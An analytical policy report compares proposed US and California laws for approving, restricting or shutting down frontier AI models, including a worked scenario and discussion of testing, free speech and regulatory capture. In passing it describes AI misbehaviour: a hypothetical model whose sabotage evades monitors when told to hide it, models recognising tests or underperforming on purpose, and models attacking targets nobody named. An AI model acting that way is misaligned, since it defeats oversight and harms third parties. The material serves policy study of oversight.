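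| California, nuisance and unfair competition law | Court order against dangerous testing or a planned practice | Court order to change or stop a practice | Proof in court of danger or deception | Loss of profits, if the court agrees |
| Britain | Testing if the developer agrees | No power specific to frontier models | The developer's cooperation | None for refusing a test |
| China, generative AI measures | Security assessment and filing for many public services | Correction, suspension or blocking | Test answers and company documents | Suspension of the service |

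## How would the proposed approval systems work?

China makes many companies wait for the authorities before a launch, but its system mostly checks what a chatbot writes. In the United States, legislators and companies have proposed several ways to control what a frontier model can do. An approval system, strictly defined, is a legal rule that keeps a model off the market until a public body, or someone it licenses, allows its release. Of the main bills of 2026, the American AI Security Act comes closest. Most of the others would let developers release a model without permission but give officials the power to stop it in an emergency. None of these bills had become law by early December 2026.

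### What the designers have to decide

An approval system must first define which models it covers. A law can base this on the computing used in training, which a developer can estimate in advance. The main House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Toh and Jain warn that computing becomes a worse guide to ability as training gets more efficient. The bill lets the government raise the threshold but not lower it, so a dangerous model trained with half that much computing would not be covered until Congress changed the law. A law can instead use tests of ability, as Trump's June order does, but then nobody knows whether the law covers a model until the model exists.

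Testing a model and deciding what to do with it are separate jobs. A government agency can use classified knowledge of attacks in its tests, while private testers may have worked with more frontier models but usually depend on developers for business. An official, a judge or the developer can make the decision, regardless of who tests the model.

The outcome often depends on whether the developer has to show that a model is safe or the government has to show that it is dangerous. If tests can't establish whether the model hides its actions from monitors, the developer can sell it only under the second rule.

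A deadline for the agency's decision protects developers from indefinite delay, but the law also has to say what happens if the agency misses it. If the developer may then release the model, a government can weaken the law by understaffing the agency. If the model has to stay off the market, a slow agency can effectively ban it without giving a reason.

Developers need a quick way to appeal, because a model may be out of date within months. The law can also cover training and the company's own use of a model before release. Otherwise, if the government refused to approve a model's release, the company could still use that model to help build the next one. Finally, officials need a way to withdraw a model after its release, since testers will miss some problems.

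### A review before release

Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act in the House on 10 November. MeriTalk reports that developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before first releasing it, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. They would also have to provide information about the model's training, safety tests and planned deployment. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

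The NSA would have 30 days, with one possible 30-day extension, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government didn't finish in time.

Recommendations can be more specific than a yes or no. For example, the NSA might ask a developer to limit exploit writing to vetted users and make the model's other capabilities available to everyone. The bill is now with the House Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees.

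A 2025 Senate bill, S. 2938, is harsher. Its central rule, as reproduced by Congress.wiki, would bar anyone from deploying an advanced AI system without complying with an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy. Violators would pay at least $1 million a day.

Earlier attempts at such a law have failed. A Senate bill from December 2024 would have set up a federal AI safety review office and banned the deployment of risky models. The bill is defunct, according to its entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024). Bills lapse when a Congress ends, and the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors of the 2026 bills will probably have to reintroduce them.

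### A power to stop a model

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It turns part of a broader draft they had already published into a bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) lists it as H.R. 9925.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer publishes a report on each new frontier model by the day it is released, and nobody has to approve it. The largest developers must also hire a licensed verification organisation. This requirement applies to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. At least every six months, the verifier assesses whether the company keeps catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. The bill defines "acceptable" to mean that a model's expected benefits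 outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a very useful model may carry more risk than a less useful one.

If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use, and can also act without waiting for a verifier. An order can cover the whole model or only certain users or functions.

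The process begins with a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days. Before issuing it, the Secretary normally has to warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem, but can skip this if the danger is too imminent. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, the Secretary has 30 days to hold it and decide, and the government has to show adequate evidence. The second step is a final order, which lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only with a new finding based on the facts at that time. A company that ignores an order risks a fine of up to $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully violates one risks ten years in prison.

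This process would be a large improvement on June's export-control order, because the government would have to publish its final orders with written reasons and state what the developer must do to end them. The bill also makes it the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. An administration could still try to justify an export-control order on other grounds.

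The FRONTIER Act has a serious gap in its appeals process, though. Until the Secretary issues a final order, courts can review a provisional one only on constitutional grounds. A provisional order that ended as quickly as the June controls on Anthropic's models, which lasted 18 days, might never come before a judge.

The bill's key phrase, "imminent catastrophic risk", is also ambiguous. A catastrophic risk is "a foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It is imminent if it is "present or impending". This could mean only that the risk of a disaster already exists, in which case the Secretary could act against any poorly guarded model able to break into power grids. It could also mean that a disaster has to be close, in which case the Secretary would need signs that an attack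 or an escape was near. A court would probably have to decide which reading applies.

The definition counts a model's help with weapons only if that help isn't publicly available. The government would therefore have weaker grounds for restricting a model's help with cyberweapons as open-weight models caught up, which is also when a restriction would do the least good.

Anthropic began promoting its own draft in October. It sets a similar threshold of harm but gives the decision to a judge, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, which cites Politico. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C., that a model posed an imminent threat through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or its own escape from control. The draft would bar every other agency from suspending a model. A developer would get an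 independent decision before losing any sales, but the public would depend on the judge to understand the technical evidence quickly.

Another bipartisan House bill from July would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of systems it considers capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, reports that the government could also restrict a model without shutting it down. A test of capability is easier to meet than a test of imminent harm, since a well-guarded model may still be capable of great harm.

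California may act before Congress does. Governor Newsom's expert panel recommended letting state officials order an emergency shutdown when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system. Jefferson Public Radio reports that developers of large systems would also have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days and show that they can shut their models down. Legislators can propose bills from 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on "real shutdown authority".

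The FRONTIER Act could undo much of this. It bars states from imposing new duties on developers on disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. It doesn't list shutdown orders, so California's plan for them might survive.

The News International reports that Senate Majority Leader John Thune has drafted a bill on catastrophic AI risks with Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, but it does not describe how the bill would work. Thune's involvement matters because the majority leader largely decides which bills reach a vote.

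### Rules for training and internal use

On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed five principles for a federal law that would begin before release. Common Dreams (2026) and the Greek outlet Infocom describe them:

- Companies would have to assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test advanced models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
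- Independent evaluators would work inside companies with access like an employee's.
- Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors.
- The government could block training or deployment if a model's abilities passed set limits and its safeguards hadn't kept up.

These principles are hard to reconcile with the October draft that Anthropic was promoting a month earlier, which allowed a suspension only for an imminent catastrophe and overrode some state laws. Amodei now wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. In June, Constantin had reported that the company wanted fines tied to global revenue (*Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, 2026). Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI liked much of Amodei's essay but told readers to judge Anthropic by its lobbying, since the October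 draft was the only federal bill the company had supported.

Common Dreams considers Amodei's plan more detailed than the proposals from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI. Some safety researchers still find it too weak. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI said the waiting periods were "too fast" and that nothing in the plan would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. A 60-day wait does little to slow progress if the company spends it preparing work for the model to do as soon as the wait ends.

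The California panel would let the state limit the use of AI to design AI, and would make developers disclose how much computing power they devote to automating their research. That disclosure would help a regulator enforce any waiting period, which it can't do without knowing what a company's computers are doing.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules were in place. Enforcing the permanent ban would require regulators to judge each model, which the pause avoids. Mythos Preview was already better than all but the most skilled people at finding software flaws, so regulators would have to decide how many such abilities make a system superintelligent.

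| Proposal | Status | Who could stop a model | Ground | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | In House committees | NSA, through its recommendations | Help with cyberattacks or weapons | Release after the review period |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Release when the developer chooses |
| Homeland Security bill | Introduced in July | Department of Homeland Security | Capability for catastrophic harm | Model stays in use |
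| Anthropic's draft | Circulating since October | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Imminent catastrophic harm | Release when the developer chooses |
| California panel | Recommended in November | State officials | Danger that the company refuses to contain | Model stays in use |
| Amodei's principles | Essay of 30 November | Government | Failed tests, or safeguards that lag behind ability | Depends on how Congress writes the law |
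| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced in September | Congress, through the ban itself | Superhuman ability | Development stays paused |

### One model under three systems

Suppose each proposed system is already in force, and a large American developer finishes a model on 1 March 2027 and plans to release it on 31 March. The model can write working exploits for well-protected systems. The evidence on deception is inconclusive. Monitors caught all the sabotage when the model made no effort to hide it, but missed most of it when testers told the model to avoid detection.

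Under the American AI Security Act, the developer gives the model to the NSA on 1 March. The NSA confirms the model's cyber ability and extends its review to 30 April. It then recommends that only vetted users get the exploit-writing functions, and the developer must agree to this before it can release the model. The deception result probably matters little, because the NSA's job is to check whether the model could help with cyberattacks and weapons. If the NSA hasn't finished by 30 April, the developer can release the model without restrictions.

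Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer publishes its own assessment and releases the model on 31 March. The verifier may criticise the monitors in its next report, but inconclusive evidence doesn't show an imminent catastrophe, though the cyber ability might on the wider reading of the phrase. If the Secretary serves a provisional order on 30 March, the order can keep the model, or just its exploit writing, off the market until 14 May at the latest. The government would need a final order after that. Anthropic's draft would lead to a similar result, but Commerce would need to convince a judge first.

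Under Amodei's principles, the developer would have assessed the risks before training, so it might have found the weakness in its monitors months earlier. Testers would then examine the finished model. The cyber result would probably put it past one of the set limits, so approval would depend on whether its safeguards were strong enough. If those safeguards had to include monitors that work even when a model hides its behavior, this model would fail and could not be released until the monitors improved.

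| | American AI Security Act | FRONTIER Act | Amodei's principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| On 31 March | Still under review | Released, unless the Secretary intervenes | Possibly blocked |
| Effect of the cyber result | Likely restrictions | An order only if the risk is imminent | Stronger safeguards required |
| Effect of the deception result | Little | A criticism in the verifier's report | Could block release |
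| Use inside the company | Continues | Continues, unless the Secretary intervenes | No work on successor models for 60 to 90 days |

The results differ because each system requires a different judgment about the same evidence. The NSA would assess what the model can do, which it can determine in a month or two. Commerce would judge whether a disaster is imminent, and an unclear test result can seldom establish that. Under Amodei's rule, the decision depends on whether the safeguards are good enough, so an unclear result can count against the developer.

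None of these answers is obviously right for this model. The American AI Security Act handles the known danger well but largely leaves out the unknown one. Amodei's rule covers the unknown danger, but it could keep a harmless model off the market for a long time, since nobody yet knows how to show that a model isn't deceptive. A better rule here would allow a limited release to vetted users and withhold the permissions that would let a deceptive model do the most damage, such as unsupervised access to other companies' systems.

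### Is it like approving a drug?

Kevin Hassett, who directs the White House's National Economic Council, suggested in the spring that the government could vet new models "just like an FDA drug". The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires companies to show that a drug is safe and effective before they can sell it. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes the stages of this process: discovery, laboratory work, trials on people, the agency's review, and monitoring after the drug goes on sale.

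Parts of this carry over well to AI. The company that wants to sell the product pays for the evidence, a small group tries it before the public does, and the agency keeps collecting reports of harm after approval. A staged release already resembles a series of trials, except that the developer decides when each stage has succeeded.

But a drug is a fixed compound with a known formula. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) points out that a model's behaviour depends on how people fine-tune it, what they ask it and which systems they connect it to. Unlike a drug, a model may also recognise that it is being tested. And most of a drug's dangers fall on the patient who takes it, while a model's user may be safe and harm someone else.

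Just Security argues that approval could still work for cyber abilities because a model either exploits a flaw or it doesn't, which makes testing fairly objective. A successful exploit does prove that the model has the ability, but a capable model may fail because the testers set the task up badly or because it underperformed on purpose. The test is therefore better at catching dangerous models than at clearing safe ones. It also measures only whether a model can attack, not whether it will attack targets that nobody told it to attack, as models did in several incidents in 2026.

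Nuclear power may be a closer comparison for the most dangerous models. Mark and Scher note that a company needs one permit to build a reactor and another licence to run it, and must include features that prevent accidents. For AI, the equivalent would be permission to train a model, then permission to use it, with isolation from the internet as a condition of both. Amodei's principles are closer to this than to drug approval because they apply before the product exists.

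### Access by purpose

An approval system could control who may use a model, rather than whether anyone may use it. Toh and Jain propose three tiers. Anyone could use models for learning, even anonymously, and developers would deliberately limit what these models can do. Models for exploration, meaning research and business, would require registration and identity checks that get stricter as the models become more capable. Full-scale frontier models would be available only to vetted organisations, with records of who used them and for what.

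An independent body would assign each model to a tier based on its capability, how autonomously it acts, how serious the consequences are in its field, and the purpose for which the developer offers it. The whole model would go in the highest tier indicated by any of these factors, so a company couldn't get a powerful model into the open tier by calling it educational.

Tiered approval would put decisions that Anthropic and OpenAI now make under public criteria. There is also a case for restricting access, since students don't need a model that can break into a bank's computer systems. But Toh and Jain's top tier, which is limited to vetted organisations with a legitimate need, covers systems for autonomous operation. That includes personal assistants such as Muse, and few of Muse's users could qualify. For personal assistants, limiting what each one may do, with spending caps and restricted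 permissions, would work better than limiting who may have one.

Purpose is also hard to check. A security researcher and a criminal may ask for the same exploit, and either can describe the work as research. Tiers based on purpose therefore still depend on the vetting and monitoring that developers do today.

### Would approval violate free speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech from government restriction, and American courts are especially suspicious of rules that require permission before someone speaks. If a model counts as speech, an approval system could be unconstitutional.

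The nearest precedent is a 1990s case in which Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a licence to export Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. A court agreed that his source code was protected speech, because programmers use such code to explain ideas to each other. Mark and Scher argue that the same reasoning probably protects the algorithms that developers use to train models but not a model's weights. People don't read the trillions of numbers that make up the weights to learn someone's ideas. The case never reached the Supreme Court, so the question remains open.

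The answers people get from a model are a stronger basis for a challenge. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects text that someone uses a model to produce, and the Supreme Court has also recognised a right to receive speech. A user could argue that banning a model takes away a means of writing and a source of information.

Mark and Scher expect an approval system with proper procedures to survive anyway, because courts treat administrative licensing more leniently than a direct ban on publication. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court set out three requirements for such procedures: the restraint must last only a short, fixed period, a court must decide promptly, and the censor must carry the burden of proof.

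Anthropic's draft would do best on that test, since a judge decides before the model goes offline. The American AI Security Act sets a fixed period of 60 days, which may not count as short. The FRONTIER Act puts the burden on the government but keeps most challenges out of court for up to 45 days. Letting a judge review a provisional order within a week or so would make the bill fairer and easier to defend. A review that covers hacking and weapons is also more likely to hold up in court than one that covers opinions, because it gives officials less opportunity to reject a model for what it says about politics.

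### Who controls the testers?

Regulatory capture happens when an agency or inspector starts serving the industry it oversees. The risk is high here because a few rich companies employ many of the experts, pay the auditors and help write the bills. Anthropic's draft would let companies pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

The FRONTIER Act has better protections than most proposals. Verifiers must show they are independent of the industry, and they send each report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company can't ask for a softer version first. A verifier can lose its licence if it passes a company whose safeguards turn out to be inadequate, unless it had warned of the problem. But the bill makes verifiers immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so losing the licence is the main penalty for careless work.

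The California panel suggests that state officials could assign auditors to companies. This would address lenient auditing more directly, because auditors wouldn't need to please a company to be hired again.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, quoted by Common Dreams, argue that nobody can reliably determine a model's future dangers, so approving models one at a time would let companies continue dangerously "with a stamp of approval". The results of deception tests support the claim about predicting dangers. A law can make approval less misleading by limiting it to stated users and permissions, and by leaving the developer liable for harm. Infocom reports that Amodei wants companies to remain liable even when they have followed all the rules.

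### Staff, time and delay

At a Punchbowl News event in November, Gottheimer said that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, MeriTalk reports. The government may lack the capacity too. If six developers each submitted four new or substantially modified models a year, and an NSA team needed 30 days for each, the 24 reviews would take one team 720 days. Two teams could barely keep up, and a single team would miss the deadline for about half the models, which could then go on sale unreviewed.

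More money for testing would help. A June draft by Obernolte and Trahan authorised $100 million a year for the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. At its August revenue, Anthropic earned that much in about 14 hours. A fee on each submission could pay for far more testers without noticeably affecting the developer, though the agency would still have to hire people whom AI companies pay very well.

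Writing the rules also takes time. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act on 1 March 2027, Commerce would have until 28 August to write its regulations. The largest developers would then have a year to hire a verifier, starting when the first suitable one was licensed, so the first assessments might not begin until late 2028. By comparison, Anthropic released Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 within six months. Mark and Scher consider this mismatch between the pace of regulation and the pace of releases one of the largest obstacles to approval. Congress could reduce it by putting the essential duties in the law and leaving only the choice of tests to the agency.

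Delay also hurts users, including security teams. A full 60-day review would take up more than two-thirds of the 12 weeks between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Developers could shorten the delay by submitting a model while they were still building its filters. The law could also let security teams start early. The FRONTIER Act allows a confidential deployment for security reasons before the public report comes out, if the government gets the report first. A programme like Project Glasswing could use that rule.

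A company can accept a delay more easily when its competitors face it too, which is an advantage of a law over a voluntary pause. An amendment proposed by Representative Latta and published by the House Rules Committee would exempt companies from antitrust law when they coordinate to delay or limit a release solely to reduce AI security risks. This would remove a legal obstacle to joint delays, but it wouldn't bind a company that refused to join.

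### Developers abroad

An American law can't stop a Chinese company from publishing weights, and Trump has cited the risk of China catching up to argue for lighter rules. The FRONTIER Act covers developers that operate in American or foreign commerce, so it could in principle apply to Z.ai, but an emergency order would do little once people had downloaded copies. Gottheimer's separate China FIREWALL Act would keep Chinese open-weight models off federal government devices, but private companies could still run them.

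Amodei proposes slowing China's AI development rather than speeding up America's. Infocom reports that he wants to block shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China, cut off remote access from China to data centres, and act more firmly against distillation. If this lengthened American companies' lead, they could use more of that time to work on safety. The argument depends on the controls working for years against a government determined to get around them.

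How much approval sets a developer back in this competition also depends on which stage the law delays. A 60-day review before public release costs a developer two months of sales, but its researchers can use the model in the meantime, so work on the next one continues. Amodei's 60-to-90-day wait before a model helps build its successor would slow that work. It would protect against the models that worry safety researchers most, but it would give a foreign competitor two or three months to catch up each time.
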